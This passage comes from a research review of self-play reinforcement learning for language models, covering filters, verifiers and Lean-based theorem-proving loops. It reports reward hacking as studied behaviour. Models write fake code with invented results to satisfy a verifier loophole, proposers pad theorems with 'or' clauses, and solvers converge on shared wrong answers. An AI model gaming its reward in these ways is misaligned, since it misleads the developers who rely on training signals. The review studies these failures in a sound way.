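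They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on majority-vote labels and true labels, for 20 steps each. Across MATH-500, training on votes raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 points, about 90% of the 26.2-point gain from true labels. It raised the accuracy of the majority over 64 answers by only 2.6 points, about a quarter of the 9.9-point gain from true labels. Training on votes helped mostly by making the model give already popular answers more often, but it also corrected some wrong majorities. Of 66 hard held-out problems where the majority was wrong before training on votes, 13 had a correct majority afterward, about three times as many as chance would produce.

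Changing the majority answer from wrong to right does not necessarily mean the model has gained a new ability, since some of its samples may already have been right before training. Testing for a new ability would require comparing pass@k at a large k before and after training.

Frozen labels also have a drawback. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but moved the weights much less in the direction that true labels would. Fresh votes may therefore improve the model more at each step but also let it drift toward a single answer.

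Wilson and colleagues used existing problems. A proposer that repeats a few templates could make the errors worse, because a solver that misreads one version of a puzzle will probably misread the others in the same way, and the wrong labels would then push the model in the same direction. The team's runs were also too short to show a late collapse. Errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would, and after step 15 the model's outputs became sharply more random, a change the team did not investigate.

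## Experiments that separate the task filter from the reward

A self-play loop can fail because bad problems enter training or because the reward misjudges the answers. Experiments on fixed questions can test only the reward. Pu and colleagues varied both inside a working loop and concluded that the task filter matters more than the reward. Every reward they tried was stable with a strict filter, but all of them failed on Python problems without it.

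### The settings they varied

Pu and colleagues built their loop on Absolute Zero's code and trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 700 steps, starting from 32 programs. The solver predicts the output of a short Python program. Proposed problems that pass the filter enter a store of up to 16,384, and the solver trains on a mix of new and old problems, so it can train on the same bad problem many times.

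The strict filter admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the filter off, the store accepts any proposal the system can parse, even if the program crashes. The solver gets either a grounded reward, based on Python's output, or a self-consistency reward, based on agreement among its 16 answers.

The proposer earns 1 minus the solve rate over eight new attempts. In the grounded version, an attempt succeeds if it matches Python's output. In the ungrounded version, it must match the output the proposer stated. Suppose Python's output is 10, the proposer states 12, and six attempts give 10 while two give 9. The grounded reward is 0.25, but the ungrounded reward is 1 because no attempt matched the stated output. The paper's definition of the reward makes no exception for problems the solver never gets right, so a proposer can be rewarded for its own mistakes.

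Python complicates the experiment because some programs have no single output. For example, a program that turns a set of words into a list may order the list differently each time Python starts. The model's pretraining data also included a lot of Python. The team therefore repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. In this language, MAX(x, MUL(y, y)) always gives 16 when x = 3 and y = 4. The strict filter requires a result for all 25 combinations of x and y between −2 and 2, so it rejects DIV(x, y), which fails when y is 0.

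### Results with and without the filter

| Filter | Standard for the proposer's reward | Standard for the solver's reward | Python accuracy | Artificial language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Strict | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Strict | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Strict | Own stated output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
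| Off | Own stated output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own stated output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, the filter completely separated success from failure. The same split appeared on two other kinds of test, predicting a program's input and writing code.

With the filter on, giving the solver the true outputs added only about four points. An agreement reward contains no information about what Python does, so most of the rise from 0.14 to 0.67 probably came from abilities the model already had. Some of the rise may have come from the model learning to finish its answers, as with TTRL.

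In the artificial language, only the solvers with a self-consistency reward collapsed. The test had 150 expressions, so a score near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.08. The drops to 0.38 and 0.18 are well outside that margin, but the gains to 0.60–0.63 are close to it.

### How the unfiltered loops failed

Under a self-consistency reward, the solver settled on shared wrong answers, much as models did on fixed questions. Pu and colleagues tracked this by measuring the gap between the solver's average reward and its true accuracy. If all 16 answers are identical and wrong, the reward is 1, the accuracy is 0 and the gap is 1. In both unfiltered Python runs with this reward, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps.

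An example from the artificial language suggests why invalid problems do more harm under a self-consistency reward. An expression that divides by zero has no value, so a grounded reward should score every answer 0 and the problem should leave the weights unchanged. A self-consistency reward still favors the most common answer, which trains the model to agree with itself when no answer can be right.

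Solvers with a grounded reward failed on Python for a different reason. Their proposers wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. Python still returned an output, but a solver could reason correctly and still fail to match it. Pu and colleagues say the reward became uninformative as these programs filled the store.

That may not be the whole explanation. A purely random reward should leave accuracy drifting around its starting level, but accuracy in these runs fell from 0.14 to below 0.01. The wrong rewards may have shared some pattern that the solver learned. Training the proposer may also have damaged the solver, since both roles use the same weights. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

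### When the proposer has the true answers

With the filter off and the solver rewarded for self-consistency, the Python run collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They argue that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, which makes it easier for the solver to learn to give the same answer each time. The solver's reward doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct, so the proposer's access to true outputs doesn't help the solver. With the filter on, a run with the same two rewards reached 0.67.

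The evidence for this effect is thin because it rests on a difference in speed between two runs that both ended near zero. In the artificial language, the run whose proposer had the true outputs finished higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. The explanation also conflicts with a statement in the paper's introduction that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems.

### Letting some bad programs through

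The team next let programs that failed the filter's check enter the store with a fixed probability, and tested seven probabilities from 0 to 100%. Both roles used the rewards without true outputs.

| Leak | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0% | In-domain accuracy 0.674; gap between reward and accuracy 0.16 |
| 5% | In-domain accuracy 0.668; gap 0.44 |
| 20% | In-domain accuracy 0.651 |
| 40% | In-domain accuracy 0.004; mixed average 0.329, compared with 0.313 before training |
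| 70% | Mixed average 0.305, compared with 0.316 before training |

In-domain accuracy measures performance on output prediction, the task the model practiced. At a 5% leak, the solver's reward had already diverged from correctness on the training problems, while its test score had barely changed. The gap between reward and correctness could therefore serve as an early warning, but only for a developer who can check the training answers.

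At 40%, the mixed average, which includes easier problems and other tasks, was slightly higher than before training, although the model could no longer do the task it had practiced. A developer who watched only a broad benchmark average would have thought the run was weak and missed the collapse.

The share of bad problems in the store depends on both the leak rate and how many bad problems the proposer writes. If 20 of 100 proposals are invalid, a 40% leak admits 8 alongside 80 valid ones, so 9% of the new problems are bad. If 80 of 100 are invalid, the same leak admits 32 alongside 20 valid ones, so 62% are bad. A tolerable leak can therefore become harmful if the proposer gets worse, which may be why accuracy fell so abruptly between leak rates of 20% and 40%.

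Another test kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. The run matched the strict one until step 400, but by step 450 it had fallen to 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. At step 500 the scores were 0.481 and 0.686. Pu and colleagues conclude that relaxing the filter doesn't help even after the model has stabilized. Yet a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm. It is hard to see why a later leak would do more, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so chance may account for much of this difference, though it is much less likely to explain a fall to 0.004.

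### Running out of useful problems

A strict filter prevented collapse but did not keep the model improving. In the run with true outputs for both roles, accuracy rose quickly until about step 160, while the proposer supplied new problems. It rose more slowly until about step 440, as the solver practiced on stored problems, and then leveled off.

Late in training with the strict filter, only about 0.7% of proposals qualified. The proposer writes 128 proposals per step, so on average less than one new problem entered the store per step. A shortage of new problems caused this plateau, which can occur even when every stored problem is valid and every reward is correct.

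Loosening the filter to leak up to 20% did not change the share of proposals that qualified, which rose only in runs that had collapsed. Pu and colleagues say a limit on difficulty, rather than the validity check, restricted the supply of qualifying proposals. They do not define this limit in their description of the loop, but it presumably excludes problems that the solver always or never gets right. If so, the proposer was still writing programs that ran, but few of them were at a useful level of difficulty.

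The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The direct test would be to add new problems of suitable difficulty after step 440 and check whether accuracy starts rising again. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside problems from time to time but did not try it.

### Does the filter matter more than the reward?

The runs with a self-consistency reward and the strict filter stayed stable, so checking the problems with Python can be enough even if nothing checks the answers, at least for one 4B model over 700 steps. Because the filter runs every program, it is an outside check, and these runs are not evidence that a model can improve safely on its own judgment alone. R-Zero has no comparable filter, because an interpreter can't check whether a word problem makes sense.

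The claim that no reward works without the filter also needs a qualification. When a Python program has several possible outputs, the "true" output is only one of them, so the grounded reward is not fully grounded. The reward was fully grounded in the artificial language, where solvers trained with it didn't collapse. More exactly, a reward can protect the solver only if each problem has one correct answer. The filter matters so much on Python because it enforces that condition.

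Even a strict filter may only delay collapse under a self-consistency reward. He and colleagues also saw collapse when the reward came from voting on fixed mathematics problems with known answers, in some runs only after 700 steps. Their runs on small problem sets stayed stable, so Pu and colleagues' filtered runs may have lasted partly because so few new problems entered the store.

An execution filter also cannot detect a program that answers the wrong question. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) trained the same 4B model to misread "at most 5" as "below 5", then put it in a self-play loop. The proposer wrote a one-sentence description and a program, and the solver saw only the description and the input. If the task were to count the numbers in the list 3, 5, 7 that are at most 5, the proposer's program would return 1 instead of 2. That program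 runs and gives the same output every time, so it would pass the strict filter.

In the first round of one run, Python's output matched the misreading on all 431 problems of this kind that the team could check. After three rounds of training on such outputs, the model gave the right answer at most 3% of the time. The rate rose to between 23% and 58% in four runs where a copy of the model without the planted error wrote the programs that supplied the answers. Running the code did correct mistakes about Python itself, such as the assumption that Python rounds 54.5 to 55 rather than 54.

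The usual limits on difficulty can also block a correction, because a filter that removes problems the solver never gets right can remove the ones that would expose its most consistent mistakes. Chauhan and colleagues admitted a problem only if between one and seven of the solver's eight attempts matched the answer key. In another test, the planted error made the model count positions in a list from zero almost every time. The key was right on 395 of 428 problems, but the solver's attempts hardly ever matched it, so few of those problems entered training. In one run, the error had barely changed after six rounds.

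### Faulty verifiers on fixed problems

Researchers who study faulty verifiers outside self-play have found that models can learn despite many wrong rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarize a verifier by

J = (share of right answers it accepts) − (share of wrong answers it accepts).

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that guesses has J = 0. If p is the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly, their simplest model of GRPO gives

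rate of change of p = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. When J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer, and random errors affect only how fast this happens. When J is below zero, training makes the model worse.

The team tested this by randomly reversing rewards while Qwen2.5-3B trained on 10,239 programming problems. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps.

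| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Accuracy before training was 12.8%, so the results changed direction close to where the formula predicts. Training ended with the noisy runs still two to six points behind the clean one, so it is unclear whether they would eventually have caught up. Accepting wrong answers also did more harm than rejecting right ones at the same J. The formula predicts this early in training. With the model at 12.8%, σ is less than half as large when the verifier only rejects right answers as when it only accepts wrong ones, so learning should be about 2.3 times as fast.

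Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in Qwen3 8B on a small set of Python problems. They reversed the rewards for a problem's whole group of answers at once, with a new random draw each time the problem came up. Reversing 20% of groups lowered scores by less than one point on average, and reversing 30% lowered them by about two, but the drop was large from 40% upward. These estimates are rough; at 20%, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

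Reversing the rewards for a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is 1 − 2q times the correct one, so it still has the correct sign when q is below one half. Errors on individual answers did more harm. With 10% of individual answers reversed, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 when whole groups were reversed and 0.884 without errors.

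Random errors do less harm than those of a real verifier, which may make the same mistake every time. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a 4B model as judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's ratings went up. With a 30B judge, the score reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 peak with real tests. Each of these results comes from a single run.

Pu and colleagues compare their leak experiment with Rad and colleagues' work by treating the filter as a verifier of problems, for which J is 1 minus the leak rate. The self-play loop collapsed at a 40% leak rate (J = 0.6), whereas Rad and colleagues' model still improved at J = 0.3. Pu and colleagues infer that self-play makes errors more damaging, because bad problems change what the proposer writes next.

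The comparison does not establish that, because Rad and colleagues used J to measure how well the verifier judged answers, while Pu and colleagues used it to measure how well the filter judged problems. The solver in the leaking runs had a self-consistency reward, which can favor wrong answers even when the filter's J is high.

Collapse with a positive J also happens without a proposer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models on long decimal sums with a verifier that also accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the models learned to write fake code with an invented result, and accuracy fell to near zero. When it was "Certainly", they mostly kept reasoning properly, and accuracy only leveled off early. In another test, the verifier also accepted answers close to the correct one. Accepting them on only one side of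 the correct answer led to worse results than accepting them on both, even though it meant fewer verifier errors at the start.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and also concluded that the pattern of a verifier's errors matters more than their number. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger can stop or reverse it. A model can always trigger a self-consistency reward's errors by repeating itself. That could explain much of the collapse in the leaking loop without any amplification by the proposer. To measure how much the loop adds, researchers could freeze the problems from a leaking run and train a fresh model on them with the same reward.

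## Long training runs checked by a proof assistant

Proof assistants avoid two problems with other ways of checking answers. A majority vote can reward a wrong answer, and a Python program can return an output that the solver had no way to predict. Most of the results below use Lean, a proof assistant in which a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks every step and accepts the proof only if the theorem follows from Lean's axioms.

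Self-play can stop improving even when Lean checks the proofs and prevents wrong rewards. A valid proof only establishes that a theorem is true, so a proposer can still fill the training set with theorems that are true and difficult but useless for training the solver.

### New theorems aimed at unsolved ones

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a loop of this kind for about 200 rounds, far longer than most earlier tests. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, has a solver, a proposer and a judge called the Guide. All three start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs, but they don't share weights during training.

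The goal is to prove as many of the 3,323 target theorems as possible. They range from school exercises to undergraduate mathematics. People wrote most of the original problems, and a model translated them into Lean. The team removed targets that existing provers proved easily, that a prover could disprove, or that GPT-5 mini labeled impossible.

In each round, the solver attempts every target eight times. For each target that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes one related theorem, which should be easier to prove and help with the target. The solver also attempts each related theorem eight times. It then trains on its correct proofs of theorems with a solve rate of 0.5 or less.

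The human-written problems stay in the loop throughout, both as training problems and as the starting point for every theorem the proposer writes, so the loop is not closed.

The proposer's reward is a product:

reward = (difficulty score) × (Guide score).

The difficulty score is 0 if the solver never proves the theorem, or if the theorem's solve rate is among the highest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is 1 minus the solve rate, as in Absolute Zero. The Guide rates how relevant the theorem is to its target (0 to 5), how complex its conclusion is (0 to 4), and whether it has unnecessary premises (0 or 1). Its score is

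relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero.

Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, so the difficulty score is 0.75. The Guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, which makes a Guide score of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, out of a possible 7. Now suppose the solver proves another theorem only once, but its conclusion is a long chain of unrelated alternatives. Its difficulty score is higher, at 0.875, but the Guide score is 0 and so is the reward. Without the Guide, the second theorem would have earned more than the first. (Before training the proposer, the program rescales the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1.)

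The Guide score penalizes clutter more than irrelevance. A tidy theorem unrelated to its target can still score 4, half the maximum.

The Guide's weights stay fixed during the loop. Bailey and colleagues partly set its standards themselves by running a long trial, reading the theorems it produced, and rewriting the Guide's instructions to penalize the faults they saw. They also trained the Guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model gave its ratings in a usable format only about half the time.

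### What 200 rounds achieved

After 6.3 million attempted proofs, the 7B model had proved more of the targets than the 671B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could prove with four attempts per target. But the 7B model had made 1,600 attempts at each target, eight in each of 200 rounds, so the result doesn't show that it is the better prover on a single try.

A fairer comparison is with plain reinforcement learning, in which the solver trained in the same way but only on the targets. The team tried three reinforcement learning methods, tuned the learning rate for each, and used the best as the baseline. Self-Guided Self-Play passed that baseline's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own estimated ceiling was 7% higher.

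Bailey and colleagues estimated the ceilings by fitting a curve to the share of targets solved after C attempts:

share solved = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ).

R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the number of attempts needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how sharply the curve bends. If B were 1, the solver would be halfway to the ceiling after M attempts and three-quarters of the way after 3M. The formula has a ceiling built in, so a good fit does not show that one exists.

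The estimated ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play is 67.1%, so about a third of the targets would stay unsolved however long the run continued. Some of these may be impossible to prove, because the team removed only the targets that GPT-5 mini classified as unsolvable and kept the uncertain cases. A stalled score may therefore partly reflect false statements among the targets.

Plain reinforcement learning did not prove 1,346 of the targets in four million attempts. Self-Guided Self-Play proved almost 10% of these within eight million attempts. Part of that difference comes from the longer run. Part also comes from how the team chose these theorems, because a second run of plain reinforcement learning would probably prove a few that the first one missed.

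The main score also can never fall, because it counts a target as solved if the solver has ever proved it, so a decline like R-Zero's would look like a plateau. The solver's pass@8 on the targets rose steadily during training, which is good evidence against a hidden decline. But the solver trained on all these theorems, so the scores don't show how much better it became at proving new ones.

### Removing the Guide, the targets or the training

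The team then removed parts of the system.

| Version | Proposer sees an unsolved target | Proposer keeps training | Guide scores the theorems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Best; estimated ceiling 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Estimated ceiling 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Better than plain reinforcement learning, but below the versions above |
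| Targets hidden | No | Yes | No | No better than plain reinforcement learning |

Without the Guide, the generated theorems deteriorated badly. After about four million attempts, the proposer began to write long conclusions of clauses joined by "or". Over 80% of its theorems eventually had this form, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to the targets' values.

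The reward gives the proposer an incentive to write such theorems. Proving any one clause is enough to prove "A or B or C". If each clause has an even chance of being true, independently of the others, a theorem with one clause is true half the time and a theorem with three is true 87.5% of the time. Adding clauses therefore makes the proposer less likely to write a false theorem, which would receive no reward, while the solver still has to work out which clause to prove. Bailey and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the proposer without a Guide produced far more theorems suitable for training, yet these did not help the solver prove more targets.

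Despite this deterioration, removing the Guide lowered the estimated ceiling by only 1.6 points. When the team refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling varied by 1.1%, and leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered it by 1.6%. The Guide's effect on the ceiling is about as large as the uncertainty in the estimate. The full system was ahead throughout the run, so the Guide probably did help, but much less than the contrast between the theorems suggests. One reason may be that the solver made most of its progress before the theorems deteriorated. In that case, the Guide would matter more in a longer run.

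Showing the proposer the targets made a bigger difference. The version with hidden targets also lacked the Guide, so it should be compared with the version that lacked only the Guide. That version clearly beat plain reinforcement learning, but the one with hidden targets did not, even though its proposer wrote many theorems that were provable but hard for the solver. Of the four versions, the one with hidden targets is the most like Absolute Zero, since its proposer works from a general instruction and its reward depends only on the solve rate. Its solver may have learned to prove other kinds of theorems, which a score based on the targets would not measure.

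Freezing the proposer prevents it from learning to exploit its reward, but also stops the theorems from getting harder. The solver soon learned to prove the theorems the frozen proposer could write, and the number of useful new theorems fell over time. Pu and colleagues' loop also ran short of useful problems, although its proposer kept training.

Whether self-play helped also depended on how the solver was trained. When the solver trained with CISPO, a method that compares answers within a group much as GRPO does, its policy entropy fell quickly. Its eight attempts to prove a theorem then tended to all succeed or all fail, and the proposer gets no reward in either case. The estimated ceiling with CISPO was essentially the same with or without self-play. When the solver instead trained only on correct proofs of harder theorems, its entropy stayed stable and the proposer learned to write theorems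 with a range of solve rates.

Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 targets that the solver proved. As the solver got closer to proving a target, the theorems written for that target were more often suitable for training. They take this as a sign that the new theorems helped, but one would expect the same trend if the solver and the proposer were just improving with time, since the rounds just before a proof are also the latest.

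It is less clear how well the Guide would catch faults that nobody anticipated. The measures that did not deteriorate, the length of conclusions and the number of "or" clauses, are closely related to what its instructions penalize. A proposer trained for longer might find a kind of useless theorem that the instructions don't mention. Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide would not be enough for the hardest problems, and suggest training it to recognize which theorems lead to solving a target.

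### Starting from proved theorems

An earlier system, the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), already had a problem with artificially complicated theorems. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025), who both later worked on Self-Guided Self-Play, took nearly the opposite approach to writing new theorems. STP's proposer starts from a theorem that the solver has already proved, its proof, and a lemma used in that proof, and writes a related theorem. For example, it generalized "1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1" to "1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ".

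The solver tries each new theorem 32 times. The proposer then trains on the theorems that the solver proved one to eight times and whose proofs use the given lemma. To discourage needless complexity, STP divides the length of each theorem's shortest proof by the length of its statement and discards the lowest fifth. A statement of 200 tokens with a proof of 100 scores 0.5, while a statement of 50 tokens with a proof of 200 scores 4, so the rule removes long statements with short proofs. STP also gives more weight to theorems that resemble the unproved ones in an existing collection, which keeps the proposer from settling on a single topic but makes the variety of its theorems depend partly on outside problems.

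That collection, LeanWorkbook, has about 89,000 statements translated from ordinary language. After 48 rounds and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of them. The previous best was 13.2%, from expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own correct proofs of a fixed set of theorems. That result came from a different model, but STP also clearly outperformed expert iteration when Dong and Ma ran both from the same starting model.

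A fixed set of statements eventually yields few new proofs. Dong and Ma measured this in a separate run with another proof assistant, Isabelle. The model they examined had proved about 11% of the statements, and only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the rest succeeded, or about one in 19,000. The solver proved at least 47% of the theorems that the proposer wrote, so it had far more correct proofs to learn from.

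STP's score of 28.5% also understates how well it did, because some of the statements cannot be proved. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that 13 were unprovable, often because the translation or the original problem had left out an assumption. Lean does not detect such omissions, since it only checks that a proof is valid for the statement as written. They estimate that between 38.7% and 68.5% of the collection is provable, which would mean that STP proved between 42% and 74% of the provable statements.

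STP's results include tests on separate problems, while the main results for Self-Guided Self-Play do not. On miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems, the final model proved 65.0% with 3,200 attempts per problem, compared with 54.9% for a model from the same family trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain on ProofNet, a set of college-level problems, was much smaller, from 22.0% to 23.9%.

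Dong and Ma periodically restarted STP's training from the original model, using all the correct proofs collected so far, because the solver might otherwise forget earlier skills. They trained the final model in the same way to avoid the instability caused by constantly changing training data. A proof that Lean has accepted stays correct, so it can be reused for training even if the current weights have deteriorated. A loop that relies on votes can't safely reuse its stored answers this way, because many of them may be wrong.

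These precautions may not have kept the theorems varied. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), which presents another theorem generator, STP's output clusters on certain topics even when its starting theorems are diverse. When Bailey and colleagues ran STP on their own targets, it led at first, but Self-Guided Self-Play overtook it after about a million attempts.

*GAR* (2025) trains a proposer to turn existing problems into harder ones while training a solver to prove them. Starting from the same 7B model as Self-Guided Self-Play, *GAR* raised the share of ProofNet problems solved within 32 attempts from 22.58% to 25.81%. This kind of training can thus improve performance on held-out problems, but the gains so far are modest.

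Minimo, a 2024 system by Poesia and colleagues, comes much closer to a closed loop. It starts with only the axioms of a small formal language and learns to prove theorems. It ran for five rounds, too few to reveal a late plateau. Even so, *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) points out that Minimo's proposer tended to write longer and more complicated theorems rather than deeper ones. The paper adds that a solver can keep proving more theorems without learning much mathematics, for instance by working through ever more complex arithmetic.

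### AlphaProof's variants of a single problem

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses generated problems in a more limited way. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof's main training. Many are different translations of the same problem, and some are wrong. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it can learn even from a faulty translation, whereas the solver in Self-Guided Self-Play learns nothing from a false theorem.

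AlphaProof uses the generated variants when it can't find a proof of a problem by searching. Google's Gemini model, guided by examples from a set of 791 pairs of problems and variants, writes simpler versions, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. A program creates other variants by systematically changing the problem's assumptions or goal. The most promising variants become starting points for more, in up to 15 cycles, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original problem until it finds a proof or uses up its allotted computation.

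The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two held-out sets, one from the International Mathematical Olympiad (excluding geometry problems) and one from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Compute is the average per problem, measured in time on one of Google's TPU chips.

| Method | Compute | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search only | 12 hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
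| Training on variants | 50 days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants | 500 days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Training on variants added about 15 points on each set compared with 12 hours of search, but it used 1,000 times as much compute. Extending search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, had added 10.5 and 11.5 points. If search had continued to improve at that rate, another thousandfold increase would have added about 12 to 14 points. The variants may therefore have contributed less than the table suggests, unless search alone would have stalled, which is quite possible on the hardest problems.

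At the 2024 Olympiad, this training produced proofs of three of the five non-geometry problems, each after two or three days. One of these problems was the hardest of the competition, and only five contestants solved it.

Gemini does not learn from AlphaProof's results during this process, so Bailey and colleagues would call Gemini a frozen proposer. Their own frozen proposer ran out of useful theorems, but AlphaProof has less need for an endless supply because it has a huge set of variants for each problem and stops working on a problem once it has a proof. A person still has to choose the problem, and Hubert and colleagues don't test whether AlphaProof could keep improving by choosing its own.

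### What laboratories have disclosed

The AlphaProof paper explains in detail where the training problems came from and how the variants were used, but the system that competed in the Olympiad dates from July 2024. More recent accounts from laboratories may use similar language without describing self-play with a proposer. *MaxProof*, published in 2026 by the Chinese company MiniMax, describes how the company improved mathematical proof in its M3 model. MiniMax trained three expert models, one to write proofs, one to find errors and one to repair proofs. The final model then refines its attempts at a proof over several rounds of a search called "self-iteration". This is not a self-play loop, because none of the three experts writes new problems and the self-iteration takes place after training.

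Other systems are known mainly by their results. Chen and Li mention some that reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad and others that reportedly helped with open research problems. These results show how capable the models have become, but readers can't tell from a medal or a new theorem whether the model trained on problems written by people, by another model or by itself. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't help, since Lean accepts any valid proof wherever it came from.

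## Trials that bring in documents, human examples or outside tools

In the Lean experiments by Bailey and colleagues, self-play beat ordinary training only when the proposer was given theorems from outside the loop. Wang and colleagues raised their model's score by adding outside problems after their loop had stalled. Other teams have used outside input from the start, partly because they argue that a closed loop can only rework what the model already contains.

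Outside material can help by suggesting problems that the model would not have generated alone and by supplying answers more reliable than the model's own. Several of the trials below did both, so it takes some care to tell which one helped.

### Documents that only the proposer sees

In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 web documents, writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. The solver, which is the same model, sees only the question.

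In a closed loop, the proposer and solver have the same information, so if a question is hard for the solver, the proposer's answer is probably unreliable too. With a document, the proposer can copy an answer it could not have worked out, so a hard question can still have a reliable answer.

One passage gave the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun, 149.6 million km. At step 50, the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter. At step 480, it described an alien moon of the same size, 374,000 km from its planet, that exactly covers a star as large as the Sun, and asked how far away the star is. The solver has to calculate 374,000 × 1,391,000 / 3,475, which is about 149.7 million km, and choose the nearest option. The proposer only had to copy 149.6 million km from the passage. The proposer's prompt includes an instruction to try its own question, but no outside check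 confirms that the question leads to the copied answer.

The table shows averages over 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning. In the "fixed 32B proposer" column, a larger model with fixed weights wrote the questions from the same documents.

| Model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed 32B proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
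| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

R-Zero differs from SPICE in more than its lack of documents. Liu and colleagues made a closer comparison by running SPICE on the 4B model with and without the corpus. It scored 43.9 with the corpus and 40.7 without it, so SPICE still achieved more than half of the gain without the corpus.

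The choice of documents affected what the model learned. With only mathematical documents, the 4B model averaged about 53 on the mathematics tests and 30 on the general ones. With only general documents, it averaged 44 and 37. The paper reports that a mixture of the two was best overall, but the individual test scores it lists average 45.0 for mathematical documents alone and 44.9 for the mixture.

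SPICE rewards the proposer most when the solver is right half the time. Liu and colleagues report that this reward beat Absolute Zero's by about four points. However, the scores they list for Absolute Zero's reward match those of the original Absolute Zero system, which used no documents, on all 11 tests, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

Training lasted 640 steps, and the proposer and the solver were both still changing at the end. The step-200 solver correctly answered 55% of the questions from the step-200 proposer, but only 35% of those from the final proposer. The final solver correctly answered 85% of the questions from the step-200 proposer. The drop to 35% could partly reflect more faulty questions, but the rise from 55% to 85% is good evidence that the solver kept improving at this kind of task.

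That still doesn't prove that documents prevent a stall. Absolute Zero also trained for 640 steps and finished above its starting score, so a loop can last that long without documents. The run with documents used each one more than once, although Liu and colleagues call their corpus "near-inexhaustible".

### Questions checked against their own sources

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, had the proposer work backward from an answer. Given "Castle Drogo", it searched Wikipedia and found the castle's architect, Edwin Lutyens, and then a garden that Lutyens had created with Gertrude Jekyll. It then wrote a question about which 20th-century castle in Devon was designed by the architect who worked with Jekyll on that garden. The solver had to follow the same links in reverse, from the garden to the castle.

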